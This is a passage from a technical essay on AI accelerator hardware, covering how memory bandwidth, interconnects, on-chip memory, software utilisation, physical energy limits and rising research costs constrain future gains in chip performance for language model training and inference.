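In the newest generation, arithmetic has again grown faster than memory. Nvidia's Rubin offers five times Blackwell's inference arithmetic but only 2.8 times its memory bandwidth and 1.5 times its memory capacity, according to the same essay. Vera Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch AI's modelled index of inference capacity, and this gain is closer to the growth in memory than to the growth in arithmetic.

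### Why caches helped CPUs more

Microprocessor designers also faced a "memory wall" in the 1980s and 1990s, as processor speeds rose faster than main memory speeds. Caches eased the problem because ordinary programs repeatedly use the same small set of data.

A language model writing an answer reads every weight once per token, in a fixed order, so it doesn't need any weight again until it has read all the others. A cache that held a tenth of the weights would save at most a tenth of the reading. Serving many users together helps in the same way as a cache, by letting the chip use each byte it fetches more times, but this doesn't work for the key-value caches.

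Memory delay is an easier problem for AI chips than for CPUs. A CPU often can't identify the data it needs until the last moment, so it loses time waiting for main memory to respond. The order of a model's weights is known beforehand, so an accelerator can request them early and hide the delay. Early requests don't reduce the amount of data to be moved, however, and moving it faster requires wider connections to memory and more memory chips, both of which cost money.

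### Faster memory

HBM supplied the largest single jump. Nvidia's first GPU with HBM, the P100, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best previous model. Since then, the bandwidth of its HBM-equipped GPUs has grown 26.8 percent a year, a doubling every 2.9 years. Ma and Patterson list the generations, with the highest figures each one allows:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GiB) | Nvidia GPU | Stacks |
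|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | – | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin | 8 |

The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 24 percent a year. This gain compounded as earlier microprocessor gains did, but more slowly. Manufacturers have had to change methods to achieve it. Through HBM3E, they mostly increased the speed of each of the stack's 1,024 connections. With HBM4, they doubled the number of connections and ran each one slightly slower.

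Ma and Patterson report that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per gigabyte per second of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make and package. Over roughly the same years, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half on both measures. Prices for all kinds of memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the HBM and DDR4 price trends to keep diverging. They also point out that the capacity of the memory chips inside the stacks is growing more slowly than before. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

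One alternative they recommend is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in phones and solid-state drives. One stack would hold about 512 gigabytes, against 48 for a comparable HBM4 stack, with the same read bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it could store the weights, which don't change during inference, but not the key-value caches. Moving the weights to flash would free HBM to serve more users and reduce the number of chips needed to hold a very large model.

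Another proposal is to stack the processor and its memory vertically, with thousands of short connections between them. Memory makers have already put small processors inside memory chips, but Ma and Patterson think this suits datacenter models badly, because software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes. With the processor on a separate layer, the pieces could be about a thousand times larger. Such a stack is hard to cool, and one solution they suggest is to run the arithmetic circuits slowly, since decode, the stage when the model writes its answer, needs little arithmetic. On this view, a better chip for decode would have a lower peak speed than today's GPUs.

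### Linking chips together

Engineers can also get more bandwidth by splitting a model across more chips. Nvidia used its fast NVLink connections to join 8 H100 GPUs, and 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. If 72 B200-class GPUs share a 70-billion-weight model, each stores and reads only 2 gigabytes of weights. That leaves room for about 146 users' caches on each GPU instead of 40, and raises the possible output per GPU about 3.7 times, to nearly the 38 percent ceiling. This is probably part of why Epoch AI's index lists the GB300 at eight times the capacity of the older H200. Splitting this model across even more GPUs can't repeat the gain, because the weights already take up only 1 percent of the memory.

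Splitting a model across GPUs also speeds up replies, but delays in the links between them limit the gain. Suppose the same rack serves one user, and each of the model's 80 layers needs two exchanges of results between the GPUs. Reading the weights takes 0.24 milliseconds per token. If an exchange takes 1 microsecond, the 160 exchanges add 0.16 milliseconds, and the user gets about 2,500 tokens a second. If an exchange takes 5 microseconds, they add 0.8 milliseconds, and the speed falls below 1,000 tokens a second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would then raise the speed by only about 13 percent. Ma and Patterson therefore want networks with fewer steps between chips, switches that add up partial results on the way, and processors placed close to the network connection.

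Hot Chips' *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial by engineers from AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, gives the bandwidth and delay requirements for 2026. Splitting each matrix across GPUs requires about 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU in each direction and delays of under a microsecond. Assigning different layers to different groups of GPUs needs only 200 gigabytes a second and tolerates longer delays. Designers keep the first kind of traffic inside the rack and send the rest over a network with about a ninth of the bandwidth.

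At current signalling rates a plain copper cable reaches about one metre, so the group of processors joined by fast links can't easily grow beyond one or two cabinets. Cables with built-in amplifiers reach less than five metres. Optical links reach much further, but conventional ones cost more, use more power and fail more often than copper. Co-packaged optics, which put the conversion from electricity to light next to the processor, would reach 30 to 50 metres using about as little energy per bit as copper. In August 2025 the tutorial listed them as not yet deployed at scale. Companies have kept investing, and *We wouldn't build a GPU today* notes that the chipmaker Marvell bought Celestial AI, a developer of optical links, for $3.25 billion.

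Lockwood (2026), who helped to run large training clusters at Microsoft, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that networks needn't grow as fast because developers now prefer shorter training runs of moderately sized models. He cites data from a couple of dozen production runs, and says the very large model OpenAI released in early 2025 and soon withdrew showed poor returns from size alone. His evidence is about training, so it bears less on inference, where delays inside a rack limit how fast a single user gets an answer, whatever the size of the cluster.

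### Chips that hold weights in on-chip memory

Memory built into the processor is far faster than HBM but holds far less. Two companies, Groq and Cerebras, designed chips around it. If a chip held 250 megabytes, a 140-gigabyte model would need 560 chips before storing a single user's cache. Cerebras went furthest by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, a competitor, judge that designs relying on this memory alone are insufficient. They say that language models soon outgrew both companies' chips and that both companies later had to add external memory.

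Combining on-chip memory with HBM looks more promising. According to *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq and now pairs Groq's chips with Rubin GPUs, using Groq's on-chip memory for the decode steps that need quick replies and Rubin's HBM for the key-value caches. Other start-ups give up flexibility for speed. Tensordyne uses the logarithmic numbers that Bill Dally once proposed for Nvidia. These make multipliers smaller, which frees space for more on-chip memory, and Tensordyne says it has five times as much as Blackwell. Taalas builds the weights into the circuits, so each chip can run only one model.

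These designs partly support the case for continued gains, because engineers found a new source of speed when HBM fell behind. But on-chip memory takes up silicon, and its density improves more slowly than that of arithmetic circuits, so designers who rely on it can't count on the growth rates of the past decade.

### How much speed software leaves unused

Dan Fu bases his answer to the pessimists on low utilisation, which he puts at about 20 percent in recent large training runs and often under 10 percent in inference. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument.

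The utilisation figure for training depends on whether one divides by the chip's FP8 or FP16 peak. The forum commentator Vladimir Nesov quotes Meta as reaching 390 TFLOP/s per GPU while training its Llama 4 Behemoth model in FP8 on 32,000 H100s. An H100 can do about 980 TFLOP/s in FP16 and twice that in FP8, so Meta reached 20 percent of the FP8 peak, or 40 percent of the FP16 peak. In *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes calculates a utilisation of about 37 percent for DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Fu cites. This would agree with Fu's estimate if Fu used the FP8 peak and the blogger used the FP16 peak.

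In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion weights on A100 GPUs, and Hot Chips reports speeds of 113 to 126 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 36 to 40 percent of the A100's FP16 peak, nearly the same share that Meta reached years later. Meta therefore seems to have gained little from FP8's doubled peak, perhaps because Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model, needs more communication between chips. If so, Fu is right that training could run faster on the same chips, and gains in peak speed have overstated the gains developers received.

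Training runs can't use all of a GPU's advertised speed. One reason is that each GPU can slow down as more are added. In the 2021 run, using 50 percent more GPUs cut the time per training step by only 26 percent, and the speed of each GPU fell from 126 to 113 TFLOP/s. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* repeats a rule of thumb from Chip Huyen's book *AI Engineering* (2024) that 50 percent of the advertised speed is acceptable and 70 percent is great. Going from 20 percent to between 50 and 70 percent would make training 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast. At the rate FP16 speed has been doubling, that equals about two to two and a half years of hardware progress.

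Low utilisation is weaker evidence of waste in inference. In the worked example, 40 users kept a B200 at 10 percent of its peak even with perfect software, so a figure in single digits may mostly reflect the chip's balance of arithmetic and memory. Software still matters a great deal when a model is new. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) used SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark to test DeepSeek's V4 model on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from the day of its release, and they report a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. Since no chip can exceed its peak, a 100-fold gain for the same arithmetic per token implies that the first day's software used less than 1 percent of that peak. Most of the gain came from improving software that was unfinished at release, and engineers have to repeat this work for each new design. Fu thinks they will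 do it faster now that AI agents can help write kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU (The MAD Podcast).

Buyers can recover some speed without writing software. According to *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, the firm Silicon Data tested 3,500 GPUs at 11 cloud providers and found that memory bandwidth varied by up to 38 percent between supposedly identical H200s. One customer could get nearly 1.8 times as much text per dollar as another renting the same model of GPU.

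Larger gains in inference require changing how the model works, as Fu recommends. Shrinking each key-value cache to a quarter of its size, for example by storing it in 4 bits instead of 16, would raise the ceiling for 4,000-token conversations from 108 operations per byte to about 430, enough to use the B200's full FP16 speed. The ceiling for 128,000-token conversations would still be far too low for that.

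Speculative decoding, which Fu's company also develops, can speed up output for a single user. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were a prompt. If each check produces three tokens on average, the large model reads its weights once for every three tokens, and the 57 tokens a second in the first example become about 170, before counting the time the small model takes. The method doesn't change the answer, but longer guesses are wrong more often, so the gain levels off.

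None of these improvements can take a chip beyond its peak arithmetic speed. New hardware also keeps reopening the gap between actual and peak speed, because FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth has risen by about a third every year. Developers therefore have to do about a third more arithmetic with each byte every year just to keep utilisation from falling.

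## How far today's chips are from physical limits

A processor turns all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling system can remove only so much. Its top speed is therefore its power limit divided by the energy each operation takes. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and uses one picojoule per operation can do 1,000 trillion operations a second. To go faster at the same power, it has to use less energy per operation. Physics sets a minimum for that energy, so it is possible to estimate how much more efficient chips could become.

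### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0 whatever its previous value. Two possible states have become one, and thermodynamics requires the surroundings to absorb at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for instance, takes in two bits and puts out one, so its output usually doesn't reveal what the inputs were.

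Real transistors need much more energy than this, partly because of thermal noise. Heat pushes an electron over the barrier in an "off" transistor with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the barrier's height. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2 high, the probability is one half, so the transistor is useless as a switch. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so if each transistor has one chance to fail per clock tick, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances a second. Limiting failures to one a second takes a barrier of about 46 *kT*, or 67 times Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a similar margin of 10 to 100 times.

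Wires use even more energy. A circuit has to charge a wire each time it sends a signal along it, and Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Charging a one-micrometre wire to 0.7 volts therefore takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is 34,000 times Landauer's limit. Conventional circuits then lose this energy as heat when they discharge the wire.

Finally, one arithmetic operation requires many transistors to switch. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch during a typical operation.

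### Energy per operation and per bit moved

The H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations a second at 700 watts, or 0.71 picojoules per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic itself takes about 0.15 picojoules. The rest goes to control circuits, memory and moving data.

NVIDIA gives figures for Rubin, the newest GPU on sale, at the scale of a whole datacenter. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations a second, or 0.63 picojoules per operation. With 4-bit numbers and no sparsity, the peak is 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 0.071 picojoules per operation. These energy figures include the CPUs and networking, so they aren't directly comparable with the H100's.

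The table below places these costs on one scale, in attojoules. A picojoule is a million attojoules.

| Event | Energy (attojoules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 0.0029 | 1 |
| Switching one transistor reliably, in theory | 0.04–0.4 | 14–140 |
| Sending one logic signal, forecast for about 2030 | 200 | 70,000 |
| 4-bit operation, Rubin datacenter | 71,000 | 25 million |
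| FP16 operation, arithmetic circuit alone | 150,000 | 52 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600,000 | 210 million |
| FP16 operation, whole H100 | 710,000 | 250 million |
| Reading one bit from 128 MB of on-chip memory | 920,000 | 320 million |
| Reading one bit from HBM | about 6 million | 2 billion |

The 2030 forecast comes from the chip industry's joint roadmap, as reported in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Dallas. The two memory figures come from *LLMET* (2026), a simulation study of chips similar to Nvidia's B200. The multiples for whole operations somewhat overstate the distance to the limit because each operation erases several bits.

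When a language model writes an answer, most of the energy goes to reading memory (the bottom row). In the earlier example, a B200 with 40 users runs a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. Reading the weights once takes about 6.7 joules, or 0.17 joules for each user's token, and reading that user's key-value cache takes another 0.06. The arithmetic for the token takes about 0.02 joules. Published estimates of physical headroom mostly concern arithmetic, but eliminating its energy use entirely would save less than a tenth of the total for these steps.

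### How much room the estimates leave

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and MIT, modelled the least energy that a transistor-based processor could use for one 4-bit operation:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

The first term covers switching transistors, and the second covers charging wires. Each quantity has an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The middle values in the table are geometric means, each the square root of the product of the two ends of its range.

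| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per switch | – | 0.03–1 aJ | 0.17 aJ |
| *N*, switches per 4-bit operation | about 300 | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| *C*, wire capacitance per metre | 200 pF | 20–200 pF | 63 pF |
| *L*, wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm | 49 nm |
| *V*, supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, the transistors use about 52 attojoules per operation and the wires about 55, so a joule would power roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because the larger term dominates each draw. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that an FP16 operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which gives a limit about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give a range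 of 50 to 1,000 times.

The middle value for switches per operation matches what their figures imply for the H100, so the estimate doesn't depend on designs that need fewer switches. Most of the gain comes from three changes. Cutting the voltage to 0.24 volts reduces the energy in the wires eightfold, shorter wires reduce it fivefold, and lower capacitance reduces it threefold.

None of the three is improving at close to the required pace. Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance stayed near its present value in industry forecasts from 2007 to 2022, and they say better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of about four at most. In the roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Voltage matters most, and it has barely changed since leakage stopped its decline in the mid-2000s. Newer transistors leak far less, but some researchers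 still argue that practical chips need about 0.5 volts. At that voltage, with the other middle values unchanged, the headroom would be about 80 times instead of 200. A chip at 0.24 volts would also switch slowly, so it would need more silicon to reach the same speed.

Newer chips have already used some of the headroom. Nvidia's B300 does about 2 trillion FP16 operations per joule, about 140 times below the limit. Measured directly in 4-bit operations, it is about 370 times below. The gaps differ because halving the bits has usually doubled a chip's speed, while the conversion between 16-bit and 4-bit operations assumes that it quadruples. Ho and colleagues also count only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit, so their limit leaves out the energy needed to read weights from HBM.

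Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic. They find that the roadmap leaves about a twofold improvement in energy per switch between 2022 and 2037, and perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise makes circuits unreliable. They assume the industry's expected circuits, including the wiring and other loads that make each logic signal use 30 to 40 times as much energy as the bare transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate what would be possible if engineers could shrink those loads too, so the two estimates disagree less than the eightfold and 200-fold figures suggest. Which estimate is the better guide depends mainly on whether engineers can make fast, reliable chips that run at a fraction of today's voltage.

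Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, gives two estimates of how much more energy-efficient chips could become. The first, about a hundredfold within the current technology, is the estimate by Ho and colleagues rounded to a power of ten, so it adds no independent evidence. The second is about a millionfold if chips approached Landauer's limit, at which a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times today's figure of about 10¹³.

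No known transistor could deliver a gain of about 3 million times. Allowing a margin of 10 to 100 times for thermal noise alone would cut it to between 30,000 and 300,000 times, and the calculation also leaves out wires. It shows that thermodynamics does not limit today's chips, but it doesn't identify a technology that could close the gap.

Other published limits set the energy floor too high. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at around 0.1 picojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues as one source. But Ho and colleagues calculated a limit of about 0.0002 picojoules for a 4-bit operation and 0.0034 for FP16. NVIDIA's figures for Rubin already put 4-bit operations below 0.1 picojoules.

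### The forecast that GPUs would plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, forecast speed instead of efficiency. Across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it found that the number of cores and the process node explained 95 percent of the variation in FP32 speed. It extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and until designers could no longer build a core from fewer transistors. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and core counts stop growing in 2033. The paper forecast that speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at between 100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s. The forecast excludes tensor cores.

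NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, on sale in 2026, at 130 TFLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores, which is already inside the forecast range. This rules out 100 TFLOP/s as a ceiling for a GPU package. However, the forecast assumed GPUs of about the same size as those of 2022, and Rubin has two large compute dies. Each does 65 TFLOP/s, which is still below the range.

The main prediction, that growth will stop, is still untested. The V100 did 15 TFLOP/s in 2017, so FP32 speed has doubled about every 2.9 years since then, close to the 2.7 years that Epoch AI projected for top GPUs. At that pace, GPUs would reach 1,000 TFLOP/s in 2034 or 2035. Because the forecast range spans a factor of ten, no one can check its upper end for about a decade.

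The forecast is also less relevant to AI than it seems, because it leaves out the tensor cores that language models run on. With them, Rubin does 2,000 TFLOP/s in TF32 and 35,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 400 TFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication. Ordinary FP32 speed could level off while Nvidia keeps using its silicon for shorter formats.

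Another weakness is the use of process names to measure size. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledged this but found that the names had closely tracked the smallest transistor dimension. Yet IBM's "2-nanometre" process, announced in 2021, has gates 12 nanometres long, according to Frank and Edwards. Manufacturers can keep choosing smaller names after the dimensions stop shrinking, so a trend in names is a poor guide to when miniaturisation will end.

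### What the next process nodes offer

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems succeeded the industry roadmap that wrongly forecast 20-gigahertz processors. Its 2022 edition projected that basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028. That edition still gives the clearest figures for the gains manufacturers plan. Frank and Edwards analysed its six process nodes from 2022 to 2037.

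| Period | Energy saving per node |
|---|---|
| Dennard's rule | 2.7× |
| 1990s chips, as voltage fell with the square root of feature size | about 2× |
| 45 nm to 7 nm, average operation | about 1.2× |
| Roadmap, 2022–2037 | about 1.15× |

The third row uses data from a 2021 Google paper about its TPUs. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports that in Google's comparison the energy of an average operation improved only 2.6 times from 45 to 7 nanometres. The table divides this gain over five nodes, which together saved about as much energy as one node would have under Dennard's rule. The savings were uneven. Reading notes on the same paper, *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), give improvements of 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers, less than 2 times for wires, and 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory. Main memory improved 6.3 times because of a change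 in packaging, HBM, which put it much closer to the processor.

Frank and Edwards compared the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and found that work per joule had risen about 42,000-fold. They attribute roughly 200-fold of this to better transistors and 200-fold to better system design, or about 24 percent a year from each. The roadmap's twofold gain over 15 years is about 5 percent a year.

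Density should improve faster than energy per switch. Manufacturers are moving to nanosheet transistors, in which the control electrode surrounds thin sheets of silicon, and plan to stack transistors on top of one another later. They are also moving the wires that deliver power to the underside of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on top. Larger packages hold more dies. These changes add circuits, but each circuit still produces nearly as much heat.

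Frank and Edwards calculate that the roadmap's densest chips of 2037 could do up to 14.6 times as much work per unit area as those of 2022, but would need about eight times the power. A 700-watt GPU would become a 5,600-watt GPU of the same size. If power stayed constant, designers would have to slow the clock from 3.18 to 0.44 gigahertz, and the chip would do only twice as much work as a 2022 chip of the same size. Norm Jouppi, who leads Google's TPU design, expects chips to produce more heat per unit area every year until miniaturisation ends (Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*).

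Cooling can handle part of this increase. Cerebras already uses pumped liquid to remove up to 23 kilowatts from a wafer-sized processor, though the wafer spreads the heat over a much larger area than a GPU does. Better cooling lets each chip run faster but doesn't reduce the electricity needed for each operation.

Stacking would help more if it shortened the distance between memory and arithmetic. *LLMET* models memory built in layers above the processor, with two transistors per cell. Reading a bit from 4 gigabytes of it would take about 0.98 picojoules, a sixth of the energy for HBM. Four gigabytes is too little to hold a large model on one chip, but when 72 GPUs share a model with 70 billion weights, each holds only about 2 gigabytes of weights, which would fit. Nobody sells such a chip yet, and larger models would still need HBM.

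### Other ways to compute

**Computing inside memory.** A chip can store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current equals the product of the two, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory does the multiplication and addition of a neural network without moving the weights, which removes the largest use of energy in the B200 example. IBM's research chip HERMES works this way and, according to Katti and colleagues, reaches 9.8 trillion operations per second per watt at low precision and 2.5 trillion at higher precision. An H100 reaches about 2.8 trillion in FP8 without sparsity, so the advantage is at most about 3.5 times so far. HERMES uses an older 14-nanometre process, which leaves some room for improvement, but its cells vary from one to the next, and analog circuits drift over time.

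**Neuromorphic chips** imitate the brain by keeping memory next to small processing units that exchange signals only when something changes. Intel's Loihi 2 does about 15 trillion operations per second per watt, five times the H100's figure. Rubin has since reduced the lead, with 7 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt even counting the whole datacenter's power. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly in robots and sensors, because their software is immature and networks that communicate in spikes are hard to train.

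The brain may not be much more efficient per operation than today's chips. Frank and Edwards roughly estimate that it uses 0.029 picojoules each time a synapse, a connection between neurons, passes on a signal. Rubin's 4-bit operations each use about 2.5 times as much energy. *More than MACs* (2025), which surveys 170 AI accelerators, extrapolates that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic signal within a decade. Nobody knows how many operations a synaptic signal is equivalent to, so the comparison could be off by a large factor. If it is roughly right, copying neurons would save little energy on arithmetic, and the brain's advantage would come from storing memories where it uses them and signalling rarely.

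**Reversible computing.** Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. Engineers try to approach this with adiabatic circuits, which raise the voltage on a wire gradually and then recover most of the charge. If the rise takes ten times as long, the circuit loses about a tenth as much energy, until leakage becomes the larger loss. Frank and Edwards calculate gains of up to about 100 times over the best conventional circuits, or 400 times at the same voltage.

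These gains apply to chips that run at very low power and do little work per square millimetre, so they would need much more silicon for the same work. The calculation also leaves out the extra circuits that reversible designs require. Sandia has simulated simple adiabatic circuits in two of its older processes and finished designing a test chip in 2020, but this work is still far from producing a processor for language models.

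### How many years of growth the headroom allows

If efficiency grows by a fraction *g* a year, a headroom of *H* lasts ln *H* / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table uses three measured annual growth rates for FP16 speed per watt: 13 percent from the H100 to the B300, 40 percent for leading GPUs and TPUs, and 55 percent for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs since 2007. For the estimates by Ho and colleagues, the table excludes the progress from the H100 to the B300, so the years count from 2025.

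| Headroom | At 13% a year | At 40% a year | At 55% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× (Frank and Edwards, energy per switch) | 17 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| 35× (Ho and colleagues, low) | 29 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 140× (Ho and colleagues, middle) | 40 years | 15 years | 11 years |
| 690× (Ho and colleagues, high) | 53 years | 19 years | 15 years |
| 3 million× (Forethought, Landauer's limit) | 122 years | 44 years | 34 years |

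At 40 percent a year, conventional chips would reach the middle limit in about 2040, with a range from the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s. The faster rates partly reflect one-off gains such as tensor cores. At the recent rate of 13 percent a year, the physical limits are decades away. The first row, unlike the others, covers only better switches, and designers could extend it by reducing the energy a chip spends on anything other than arithmetic.

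These periods are closer to maximums than to forecasts, because growth can slow long before a physical limit is near, as it did in microprocessors. Frank and Edwards put the smallest energy for switching a gate at about 1,000 attojoules in 1997 and 5 in 2022. If it fell by the same percentage each year, it was a little over 200 attojoules in 2004, when clock speeds stopped rising. That was still almost 80,000 times Landauer's limit.

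## What sustained progress costs, and how well past trends predict it

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling took more work than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI chips follow the same pattern, steady improvement will require research budgets that keep growing.

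### How many researchers a doubling takes

The four economists define research productivity as

yearly growth in transistors per chip ÷ number of effective researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats growth in the number of transistors on a chip as constant at 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although laboratories also buy machines. If spending rose 90-fold while incomes rose fivefold, research effort would have risen 18-fold.

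From 1971 to 2014 effort did rise 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research counts:

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× |
| Only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors | 8× |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26× |
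| Intel alone | 347× |

The Intel row is a misleading guide to the industry. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of research spending in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects its rising share of the industry's research.

The 18-fold fall in research productivity may be overstated for two reasons. First, if researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 3/4, the fall becomes about ninefold. Second, the early figures may miss companies that have since disappeared. Bloom and colleagues included several of these, such as Fairchild, but concede that some bias could remain.

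The growth in researchers overstates the effort behind each doubling, because some of them worked on new kinds of chip for phones, cars and datacenters. The patent-based estimate of eightfold tries to exclude such work and is probably the safer figure. The productivity measure also uses percentage growth. A doubling in 1971 added 2,300 transistors to a chip and a recent one adds billions, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously.

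The pattern also appears outside chips. Research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yields grew at a roughly constant rate, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews similar evidence from other fields. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up study found rising costs outside the United States too.

Moore's law was also partly a target. Companies planned their research around the next doubling and spent what it took to reach it, so the smooth growth in transistor counts doesn't show how steeply their spending rose.

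### Factories, designs and the price of a transistor

Manufacturing and designing chips have become more expensive as well. In 2017 TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, said the company's first 3-nanometre factory would cost around $20 billion. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing an advanced chip cost about $50 million at 28 nanometres, $300 million at 7 and $540 million at 5. These estimates include software and assume a complicated chip designed largely from scratch, so many real projects cost less.

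Chip companies can afford these design costs if they sell enough chips. A $540 million design spread over a million GPUs adds $540 to each, less than 2 percent of the $30,000 that Epoch AI uses as the 2023 price of an H100. A start-up that sells 10,000 chips would have to recover $54,000 on each for the same design.

The price of the transistors themselves matters more for performance per dollar. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated what a manufacturer would charge to make a large GPU with the same number of transistors on successive process nodes. The price fell from $2,433 at 90 nanometres to $453 at 28 and $233 at 7, but was $238 at 5. The 5-nanometre process was new that year, and processes usually cost the most when they are new. Still, the estimate suggests that shrinking transistors no longer makes them much cheaper, so designers have to find most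 of the gains per dollar elsewhere.

### What the AI market pays for

Nvidia's accounts show how much money is available. The table combines annual figures from edgar.tools, which compiles company filings, with figures from Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to April (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia's fiscal years end in January.

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
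|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $26.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 8% |

Nvidia's research spending rose 3.5-fold in four years, but its revenue rose eightfold. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and total operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter. Nvidia could therefore pay for far more engineering than it does now.

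Much of the money buys more hardware instead of better hardware. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

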